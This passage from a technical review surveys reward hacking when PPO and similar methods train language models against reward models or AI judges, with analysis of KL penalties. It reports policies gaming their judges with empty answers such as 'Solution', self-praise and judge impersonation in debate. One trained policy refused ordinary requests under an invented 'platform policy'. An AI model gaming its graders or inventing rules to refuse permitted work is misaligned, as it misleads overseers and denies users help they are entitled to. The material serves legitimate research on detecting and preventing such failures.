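With a judge of the same size that gave its verdict directly, the largest policy kept improving until about step 450. The gap in parameters was the same, so it can't explain the early decline by itself. The gold judge also gave direct verdicts, though, and may have shared some preferences with the direct judge. Increasing the judge's size generally helped, even when the judge was already bigger than the policy. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, increasing the direct judge from 4 to 14 billion parameters raised the best gold Elo rating from 1,488 to 1,719, a difference that would mean winning about 79% of comparisons.

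### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from whether small policies could already find the flaw. Any language model can write "absolutely" or a needless refusal, so a larger one has no special advantage. Rafailov and colleagues found that, for DPO and similar methods, smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. By contrast, the small networks seem to have been incapable of stopping a car on the ramp. In an unseeded run by Lyu and colleagues, only 5 of the policy's 76,800 responses followed any of the studied patterns, and the policy never learned to exploit the judge with them.

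This could also explain why failures sometimes appear suddenly as models grow. An exploit with a probability of one in a million will probably not appear in a run of a few hundred steps. If a larger policy produces it a thousand times as often, it appears every few steps. Training would then produce almost no hacking at one size and a great deal at the next, even though the probability increased smoothly.

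The studies also measure different things. In the creative-writing experiment, the largest policy reached the highest peak but also declined soonest, so whether it did best or worst depends on the measure. The two policies in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* peaked at almost the same KL divergence, but the larger one had a lower KL divergence after the same number of PPO steps, so its peak came later in training, if anything. Some damage may not show up in a gold rating at all. In one of the creative-writing runs, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated checkpoint opened with the same line.

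*SpecBench* (2026) tested finished coding models and found that more capable ones had a smaller gap between their scores on visible and hidden tests, though the gap never reached zero. Weaker models passed the visible tests almost as often, but their programs failed more of the hidden ones. A small gap in a finished model doesn't show how it would behave if it were then trained for thousands of updates on a flawed reward.

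### Forecasting a larger PPO run

If the reward model stays the same, a larger policy will probably start out better and gain less from PPO. The KL divergence at which a smaller policy peaked is a more sensible first guess for when to stop than the number of steps it took to get there. But that guess is based on two policy sizes from 2022, both far less capable than current models. Upgrading the reward model along with the policy should help if the labels are good, though a larger reward model isn't necessarily harder to exploit.

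Small training runs can predict surprisingly well how a known exploit will spread in larger models. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied two loopholes deliberately placed in programming tasks, using a training method that compares many responses to each prompt. Its simulator tracks the probability that the policy will solve each problem, exploit the loophole or do something else. The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict how the exploit would spread in 4-billion-parameter models, based on their behaviour before reinforcement learning.

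The simulator predicted when half of the larger model's responses would exploit the loophole, with an average error of 11.3% across eight training set-ups. Estimates based on five real runs of each set-up were off by 23.5%. The initial rate of hacking was not enough to predict the timing, because the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of responses per prompt also affected it. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose a different order for the same problems, which let them train for almost twice as long before hacking took over.

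A similar simulator for PPO would also have to model the critic, which can delay or speed up an exploit depending on how quickly the critic learns the pattern. The simulator would need examples of the exploit from the small runs. Developers can look for exploits that didn't appear in those runs by sampling many responses from the larger policy before training and checking the highest-scoring ones by hand. This check would still miss exploits that the policy learns only as it trains, so the larger run also needs regular quality checks during training.

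## What changes when the reward comes from an AI judge?

Replacing a reward model with an AI judge changes which errors the policy can exploit. A reward model's errors come from the comparisons it was trained on, whereas an AI judge's errors come from its general training, which usually did not include grading the particular policy. PPO trains the policy to increase the score in either case, so the incentive to exploit errors remains.

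### Errors that come with the judge

A judge's main advantage is that, unlike a reward model, it doesn't depend on comparisons of the policy's earlier responses. *Llama 2* (2023) gives this dependence as Meta's reason for collecting new human comparisons before each round of tuning. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) offers direct grading by the judge as a remedy, but it is only a partial one. Broad training may help a judge with unfamiliar responses, but like the reward model, the judge is normally frozen during training, so the policy can keep exploiting any flaw it finds until someone rewrites the prompt or retrains the judge.

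Averaging removes much of the randomness in a judge's grades. Lee and colleagues weighted each score from 1 to 10 by the probability the judge assigned to it, and used the average as the reward. When their judges compared two responses, the order sometimes affected the choice, especially with smaller judges, so the researchers asked for each comparison twice, with the order swapped the second time. Neither method corrects a preference that the judge shows every time.

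The reward also depends on how the judge's task is worded and what form its verdict takes. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) compared judges that saw only an answer with judges that also saw the reasoning behind it. On one set of questions, a Qwen3-8B judge accepted 58% of answers in one condition and 88% in the other. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), asking the judge to score two responses separately matched human preferences better than asking it to pick one, on all three datasets tested. A developer can therefore change what PPO optimises by editing a few sentences, which can easily fix some flaws or introduce others.

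A policy learns to exploit some judge biases much sooner than others. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with GRPO and added a bonus to a judge's score whenever a chosen feature appeared. On instruction-following tasks, the policy began to exploit a bonus for certain words at step 116, for a particular format at step 301 and for self-praise at step 478. Early in training, the favoured words appeared slightly more often in good answers than in bad ones, while self-praise appeared more often in bad ones, so the judge's score without the bonus was already reinforcing the words and discouraging self-praise. The same should happen with PPO. In two of the study's eight combinations of task and bias, the policy never learned the exploit.

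### Empty answers that judges accept

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a collapsed training run that exposed a serious flaw in an AI judge. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while its KL divergence surged. It had learned to write only an opener such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted these responses even though it was given the correct answer to each question.

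The researchers then gave a range of judges ten responses that contained no answer, using questions from five datasets. The responses included a blank space, single punctuation marks and the word "solution" in four languages. The table shows how often the judges accepted them.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one response on one dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
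| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

The paper's headline figure of 80% is the average for the most easily fooled judge. Newer models have replaced all the judges it tested, so the exact rates are mainly of historical interest.

Rates this high can make an empty answer the best strategy. On the competition problems in MATH, Qwen2.5-72B accepted the one-word answer "Solution" 88.6% of the time. If a policy solves 60% of the problems and the judge grades its real attempts perfectly, an attempt earns an average reward of 0.60, compared with 0.89 for answering "Solution". PPO should learn this exploit quickly because it is so short.

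Larger judges weren't reliably harder to fool. Among Qwen2.5 models, the false-positive rate was lowest at 0.5 billion parameters, but that model's verdicts were close to random. The rate rose at 1.5 to 3 billion, fell at 7 to 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The school-mathematics experiment in which larger judges were harder to fool only tested judges up to about 8 billion parameters, so it would not have shown the second rise.

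Changing the prompt had mixed results. Asking the judge to reason and taking the majority of five verdicts reduced Qwen2.5-72B's average rate from 51% to 5% on one dataset, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 13% to 88% on another. Removing the question, so that the judge only compared the response with the correct answer, cut Qwen2.5-72B's rate on MATH from 79% to 3%. On open-ended questions, where a judge often needs the question to interpret the answer, the rate fell only from 62% to 50%.

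Retraining the judge worked better. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled these fragments as wrong. They added them to 160,000 graded answers and fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models. The 7-billion-parameter version, Master-RM-7B, had an average false-positive rate of 0.1% and a maximum of 2.9%. Most of the improvement in the average came from ordinary fine-tuning, since a judge trained on the 160,000 answers alone had a rate of 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the untrained model. The fragments mattered more for the worst case, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. Agreement with human graders was almost the same with and without the fragments.

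None of the ten test responses appeared among the added fragments, so the retrained judges had learned something more general than a blocklist. But a fixed list of empty answers can't show what a policy would find by searching. In the exposure study by Lyu and colleagues, blocking one exploit mostly led the policy to another.

### Rubrics and the credit they give by mistake

One way to make a judge more precise is to replace its overall grade with a rubric, a list of specific criteria for each prompt. The judge, called a verifier in this role, decides whether the response meets each criterion. If $g_k$ is 1 when it accepts criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight, the reward is

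$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

A Scale AI team tested this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak verifier or gpt-oss-120b as a strong one. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same responses, but its grades did not affect training. Before training, the strong verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects, while the weak one agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

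Every 25 steps, the team looked at the criteria that the verifier had just started to accept and measured the share that all three panel members rejected.

| Verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Between 15% and 21%, no upward trend | Between 19% and 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak verifier, the share of wrong credit could have risen without any increase in the number of mistakes. If 39 of 100 new credits are wrong at first and 39 of 60 are wrong later, the share rises from 39% to 65%. But results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by doctors, suggest that training with the weak verifier did harm the policy. Its score peaked at step 200, and it had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong verifier kept nearly all of its gain. With the weak verifier,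 the share of wrong credit in medicine rose about as much for policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

GPT-5.4 described how the verifier had gone wrong in each of 53,447 cases, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size:

- In 36% of cases, the response met only part of a criterion, such as advising a patient to call a doctor when the criterion also required stopping a drug.
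- In 35%, the verifier gave credit for something the response had only implied.
- In 29%, it accepted a related point in place of the required one, such as a general remark about dosage instead of the correct dose.

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same. A better verifier therefore seems to make the same kinds of mistake less often.

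### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Having three leading models grade every checkpoint is expensive, so the Scale AI team looked for a cheaper sign that training had stopped helping. They showed the policy the rubric $C$ along with the prompt $x$ and sampled responses $y$. They then compared the probability that the policy gave each response with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \frac{1}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x, C)}$$

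Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. If $\Delta$ is −0.2, removing the rubric lowers the probability of a typical token by about 18%. As $\Delta$ approaches zero, the policy's ordinary answers become more like those it would write if it could see the rubric.

In all four main runs, $\Delta$ closely followed the panel's scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weak verifier, the training reward kept rising almost to the end, so it did not indicate when to stop. Across the three policy sizes, stopping at the peak of $\Delta$ lost at most 0.13% of the best panel score, while following the training reward lost between 0.45% and 1.81%. The benefit was small because the panel's scores fell little after their peak.

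The measure is calculated from the policy's probabilities alone, so developers could track it during PPO without changing anything. However, it requires a rubric for every test prompt, and it depends on the policy writing good answers when it can see the criteria. The team checked this for the weak verifier, and such answers scored well throughout training. They ran each configuration only once, so the peaks might line up less closely in repeated runs.

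### A good verifier can't fix an incomplete rubric

A verifier can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse answer if the rubric omits something important. After the medical run with the strong verifier, the panel preferred the trained policy to the original model on 85.8% of prompts when it judged with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. Completeness had improved by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

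About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that rewarded particular content, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% to checking that claims were true or that unwanted content was absent. Listing what a good medical answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. As a result, the policy learned to write answers 2.8 times as long, with more factual claims and more false ones.

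HealthBench didn't reveal this problem, perhaps because 76% of its own weight rewards the presence of content. The comparison without the rubric isn't neutral either, because its judges were told to count false claims and to mark down long lists with several errors, which probably increased their preference for the original model. The strong verifier did reduce the loss in overall quality, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Since the remaining problem lies in the reward, a model trained with PPO would have the same incentive to add content.

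### When the judge and the evaluator share a blind spot

Developers often check a policy trained by one AI judge with a stronger one. This works only if the two make different mistakes. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges, some that reasoned before scoring and some that didn't, to match its scores from 0 to 9. They then trained policies with GRPO on the smaller judges' scores. The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of responses, where 100 is perfect.

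| Judge used in training | Agreement | Gold score of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct score | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, direct score with a rubric | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned without examples | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | Kept rising |

The smallest judge in the table had the lowest agreement but seemed to produce the best policies. A Llama 3.1 8B policy trained with this judge had learned to refuse ordinary requests, invent a rule that forbade them and praise its own refusal. In one response, it refused to write an essay about good habits because "platform policy" supposedly banned writing text. The policy looked good because the gold judge gave these responses high scores, even after the researchers rewrote the gold judge's prompt to target the trick.

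The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark, the policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Copying the gold judge's reasoning may have given the small judge the same weaknesses, so a policy that learned to fool one could also fool the other. Two judges of different sizes had almost the same agreement, 85.9 and 86.0, but very different effects on training, so agreement on ordinary responses is a poor guide to how a judge will behave when a policy is trained against it.

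The planted-bias experiment by Wang, Hao and colleagues gives a milder example. The policy rewarded for self-praise scored 23.7% on a strict test of instruction-following, compared with 33.3% for a policy trained without the bonus. But it scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard, where an AI judge picks the better answer (10.5% against 8.5%). Using judges from several companies, tests that a program can check, and some human reading would make this kind of failure easier to notice.

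### Training the policy to criticise itself

A judge may find it easier to spot a mistake if someone points it out. In a debate, a solver proposes a solution, an opponent argues against it, and the judge decides whether to accept it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on hard mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a single policy, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, to play both roles, using a proprietary reinforcement learning algorithm. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen throughout. It read each exchange eight times. If it accepted the solution in six of those readings, for example, the solver earned 0.75 and the opponent 0.25. The paper calls the opponent a critic, but this is unrelated to the critic in PPO.

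When the solver had no opponent, the judge's reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver began to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the opponent, and these appeared in about 90% of its responses by 30% of the way through training. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. When an opponent debated the solver, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without debate, 74.7% with debate, and 77.3% when a program checked the answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the unaided judge and the program.

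Slower training may explain some of the extra stability. The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the solver. A run without an opponent at the same low learning rate would help separate the effect of the opponent from that of slower training. The difference in peak accuracy is small, and the estimate for training on checked answers comes from a single run.

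Debate worked only with a word limit on the opponent. Without one, the opponent wrote increasingly long critiques, the judge favoured them, and the opponent won on almost every problem. This left the solver with almost nothing to learn from. If the judge accepted 3% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones, for example, a correct solution would earn only 0.01 more reward on average. In a post about the work, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed in these early experiments. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented the collapse. However, a short critique may leave no room to explain a subtle error, and the opponent still used bold type and capital letters to sway the judge.

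Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the opponent may argue dishonestly, since developers would deploy only the solver's first answer. The judge must still reward correct answers more often than wrong ones. *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, a concurrent study by Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), shows how far the judge can deteriorate while still doing so. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to debate before a Llama 3.1 8B judge, using policy gradients, with group averages in place of PPO's critic. The opponent learned to attack every solution harshly. In one version, it first agreed with the solver, then condemned the solution in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the solver's accuracy kept rising and ended above that of a solver trained without an opponent.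 The study reports results from one random seed.

The judge's ability also matters. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, letting the solver answer the critique improved accuracy. With the standard judge, an extra turn made no difference. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate without training and found that it helped only judges above a certain level of capability.

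Kenton and colleagues also had the judge choose between two solutions, hoping that a correct one would expose a wrong one, but the policy exploited this judge sooner. Training on 20% of the problems also sped up the exploitation. Policies trained by a judge had a smaller gap between their rewards on training problems and on new ones than policies trained on checked answers. This may be because one trick can fool the judge on many problems, while solving each kind of problem takes different mathematics. If so, a few exploitable prompts might be enough to teach the policy a trick that it then uses on the rest.

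With PPO, a debate would make rewards harder for the value critic to predict. The expected reward for a solution depends on how persuasive the opponent is, and the opponent keeps improving, so the critic's predictions would lag behind. Nobody seems to have tested how much this matters.

### Does AI feedback work as well as human feedback in PPO?

Very few studies directly compare human and AI feedback in PPO training. The closest is the AlpacaFarm experiment by Dubois and colleagues, which trained reward models on each kind of label. Heavy optimisation eventually lowered quality when the labels came from crowdworkers, but not when they came from a single GPT-4 prompt. Agreement rates didn't predict this difference, since GPT-4 agreed with the human labellers 65% of the time and they agreed with each other 66% of the time. Because the experiment used reward models, it doesn't show what happens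 when PPO trains directly on an AI judge's grades.

Lee and colleagues ran the best-known comparison of AI and human labels, using a version of REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method than PPO, with a learned value model as its baseline. People preferred summaries from the policy trained on AI labels to those from the supervised fine-tuned model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the policy trained on human labels. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. People rated 88% of responses harmless after training on AI labels, against 76% after training on human labels and 64% before reinforcement learning. The results may well carry over to PPO, which uses the same kind of reward and baseline.

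Having the AI judge grade responses directly worked at least as well as training a reward model on its labels. With a small judge, people preferred the summaries from direct grading 60% of the time over those from a reward model trained on the same judge's labels. These runs date from 2023 and don't show whether the advantage would last through the much longer training in which later policies learned to exploit their judges.

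*RLTHF* (2025) found a larger gap between policies trained on human and AI labels, but it used DPO rather than PPO. On HH-RLHF, the policy trained on GPT-4o's labels had a win rate of 49.2%, compared with 55.7% for human labels. On Reddit summaries, the gap was one point, with 59.2% for GPT-4o's labels and 60.2% for human labels, but it grew to almost four points when the cheaper GPT-4o mini supplied the labels. The quality of AI feedback therefore depends on both the labeller and the task, so parity on summaries is weak evidence of parity on other tasks.

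## What does the KL penalty prevent, and when does it fail?

The KL penalty discourages responses that the reference model would rarely write, but it doesn't correct any error in the reward. Whether the penalty is large enough to prevent reward hacking depends on how large the errors are and how rare the responses that exploit them are under the reference model.

### The best policy under a penalty

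For a single prompt, let $\pi(y)$ be the probability of response $y$ and $r(y)$ its proxy reward. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, training tries to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Because $r(y)$ equals $\beta\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the two sums combine into one:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

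The denominators don't add up to one, so they aren't probabilities. Dividing each by their total, $Z$, gives a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes $\beta\log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, an identity that *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also derives. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

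Suppose the reference model gives three responses probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives them 28%, 38% and 34%. With $\beta = 0.5$ it gives them 7%, 27% and 66%, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the third response gets over 99.9%.

The formula also shows when an exploit takes over. If an exploit has a reference probability of $p$ and scores $\Delta$ points more than everything else, it gets about half of the probability at

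$$\beta = \frac{\Delta}{\log(1/p)}$$

For an exploit with a probability of one in a million and 3 undeserved points, this is 0.22. The best policy uses the exploit in 2% of responses at $\beta = 0.3$, in 77% at 0.2 and in 99.8% at 0.15, so a modest change in $\beta$ can turn a safe run into a hacked one. Raising $\beta$ to prevent this equally suppresses a rare response that deserves its 3 extra points.

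PPO may stop well short of this optimum, for example if the policy never samples the exploit. In OpenAI's 2022 experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as early stopping.

### In the reward or in the loss

PPO applies the KL penalty in the reward, while GRPO usually applies it in the loss. The difference matters because training software differentiates the loss but treats the reward as a fixed number. Let $\ell_t = \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ be the log-ratio for one token. A penalty in the reward contributes $\ell_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ to the gradient. If the responses come from the current policy, the average of these contributions, summed over each response, is the correct gradient of the KL divergence.

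When $\ell_t$ is in the loss, the software differentiates it directly and gets $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. This gradient averages to zero because probabilities sum to one, so any increase must be balanced by decreases elsewhere. The penalty then adds noise without pushing the policy in any direction on average, as *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) also points out.

GRPO therefore uses a different estimate, known as K3:

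$$u_t - 1 - \log u_t, \qquad u_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}$$

K3 is never negative and usually varies less than the plain log-ratio, K1. Its gradient in the loss is $(1-u_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, where $u_t$ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. If the policy has made a token 1,000 times as probable as the reference model does, K1 in the reward opposes the change with a weight of 6.9, while K3 in the loss opposes it with a weight of 0.999, which can never exceed 1. GRPO, which puts K3 in the loss, should therefore do less to suppress behavior that is rare in the reference model, and exploits are often behavior of this kind. According to *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), putting half the square of the log-ratio in the loss recovers the correct gradient.

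Because PPO puts the KL penalty in the reward, generalised advantage estimation also penalises a token that leads the policy into strange text for part of the drift that follows. In GRPO the penalty is in the loss, so each token is penalised only for its own drift.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared the options by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics with RLOO and a program that checked answers. K1 in the loss made several runs unstable, and K3 in the reward caused partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$ they tried. The other two combinations were stable, but K1 in the reward gave better models than K3 in the loss. At $\beta = 0.05$, the Qwen model trained with K1 in the reward scored 6% higher on mathematics and 19% higher on college science questions, in relative terms, than the one trained with K3 in the loss. For Llama,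 the gains were 16% and 4%.

PPO normally uses the best-performing combination. The result may be weaker in PPO runs that take several gradient steps on each batch, because the responses then no longer come from the current policy and every version of the penalty has a biased gradient.

### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed error

Even a correctly computed penalty can fail if some errors in the proxy reward are large enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the proxy reward as true reward plus error and study what happens as errors become more extreme. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential decay, and light-tailed otherwise.

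Suppose a policy raises the total probability of some set of responses from $q$ to $\alpha$ and otherwise leaves the reference model's proportions alone. The KL cost is

$$\text{KL} = \alpha\log\frac{\alpha}{q} + (1-\alpha)\log\frac{1-\alpha}{1-q}$$

The policy could add 10 undeserved points to its average reward if the reward were about 100 points too high on 10% of responses, or 1,000 points too high on 1%. The table gives the KL penalty for each option when errors above $t$ have probability $e^{-t}$ (a light tail) and when they have probability $t^{-3}$ (a heavy tail).

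| Size of error | Share of responses needed | KL cost, light tail | KL cost, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 9.7 nats | 1.1 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 nats | 0.15 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10.0 nats | 0.02 nats |

When reward errors are light-tailed, larger errors are so rare that seeking them out does not reduce the KL divergence needed to reach a given average reward, but when errors are heavy-tailed, the divergence needed falls towards zero. Kwa and colleagues prove a general result for heavy-tailed proxy rewards. For any target average reward and any KL limit, however small, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the limit. Such a policy may be no better than the reference model in true reward, an outcome they call catastrophic Goodhart.

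A single overrated response can be enough to defeat the KL penalty. Suppose a response has a reference probability of $e^{-50}$, so low that no one would ever see it in ordinary sampling, and the reward model mistakenly gives it 10,000 points. Producing it 1% of the time adds 100 points to the average reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.44 nats. At $\beta = 0.05$, the penalty is 0.02 points. The other 99% of responses are as good as before. If rewards were normally distributed, the same divergence could raise the average by at most 0.94 standard deviations.

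By the earlier formula, $\beta$ would have to exceed 200 to keep this response below half of the best policy's output. At that strength, ordinary differences in quality would barely affect training. For a heavy-tailed reward, $Z$ is infinite at every $\beta$, so there is no best policy.

A fixed limit on KL doesn't solve this either. Kwa and colleagues describe a policy that can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it hacks and how severe the hacks are. Good answers also use up some of the KL budget. Once the hacks are severe, the policy loses less reward by giving up quality than by hacking less often, so they expect quality to fall back towards its starting level. The 2026 KL budget law doesn't rule this out, because it assumes normally distributed rewards.

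Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, the best policy's average true reward grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero. Under these conditions, weakening the penalty raises the true reward along with the proxy.

The result depends heavily on the error being independent of true reward. In an example adapted from the paper, true reward has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model scores every response perfectly unless its true reward is between −1 and 1. For those mediocre responses, it adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. Every error is light-tailed and averages zero, yet nearly all of the highest scores go to mediocre responses. However hard someone selects on the score, the average true reward can't stay above 1. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind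 of dependence explains why OpenAI's PPO policies overoptimised even though open reward models look light-tailed.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from OpenAssistant and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama 7B chat model. The OpenAssistant model's scores were roughly normally distributed, as were Starling's scores on the Llama texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but the Llama texts are closer to what a policy would write.

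Sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so they also used an adversarial search to find token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored only about 2.2, and Llama's probability of generating it was about $e^{-1340}$. Using it in 1% of responses would increase the KL divergence by 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03 points.

This is reassuring about catastrophic Goodhart in its strict form, though the evidence is narrow. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and both reward models are old. The tests also measured the whole reward instead of its error, which nobody can observe without knowing the true reward. Most importantly, the texts came from a model that hadn't been trained against Starling. PPO changes what the policy writes, so the tail late in a run may differ from the tail at the start.

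An AI judge that grades from 1 to 10 can't produce a heavy-tailed reward, because no error can exceed 9 points. Developers can also bound a reward model's scores. Bounding the reward prevents unlimited proxy gains, but the policy can still gain enough from a bounded error to exploit it, as with the judge that accepted the one-word answer "Solution".

### Charging more for rare responses

KL is weak against rare, extreme responses because it grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue for penalising the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the ratio itself:

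$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] - 1$$

In the example where the response has a reference probability of $e^{-50}$, a policy that produces it 1% of the time has a KL divergence of 0.44 nats from the reference, but a chi-squared divergence of about $5\times10^{17}$.

Their case starts from a definition. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on the reference policy's own behaviour, and reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the reference policy's. If the correlation is $c$, they prove that

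$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{c}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where each $\Delta$ is the change from the reference policy and each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation under it. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the policy gains one standard deviation of proxy reward. If the chi-squared divergence is 1, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If it is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. Unlike the light-tail theorem, this result doesn't need errors to be independent of quality.

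Laidlaw and colleagues used PPO to test the idea in five environments, including a language-model task in which a larger reward model served as the true reward. The table shows the median true reward over five runs in the language task, with each method at its best penalty strength.

| Training | True reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 16.37 | 0.00 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | 0.80 |
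| KL penalty | 16.81 | 0.27 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 | 0.07 |

Each penalty prevented a severe collapse. Chi-squared did slightly better than KL, but the difference was smaller than the spread across the KL runs. The chi-squared results were also more consistent and held up over a wider range of penalty strengths. Choosing the best strength requires knowing the true reward, which developers normally don't know. The theory suggests a value based on the correlation, but the correlation has to be estimated too.

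In the other environments, the choice of what to compare mattered more than the choice of divergence. Small changes in each insulin dose can slowly move a simulated patient's glucose far outside the healthy range, so a policy can stay close to the reference in each action and still reach very different situations. Penalising differences in those situations as well as in actions improved the true reward from about −73,000 to −48,900 with KL and −47,600 with chi-squared. For a chatbot that writes one response, this is equivalent to comparing actions alone, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two methods to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

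Chi-squared is also harder to estimate from samples than KL. If a policy makes each of 200 tokens 5% more probable, the response's log-ratio is 9.8 but its ratio is about 17,000, so a few responses can dominate the chi-squared estimate.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study a whole family of penalties, the Rényi divergences. The member of order 1 is KL and the member of order 2 is $\log(1+\chi^2)$. With a limit on the order-2 divergence, the best policy is proportional to

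$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max\big(r(y)-t,\;0\big)$$

for some threshold $t$. Probability now rises in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially. If ordinary responses score about one point above the threshold, the response with 10,000 undeserved points becomes roughly 10,000 times as probable, which still leaves it below one in $10^{17}$.

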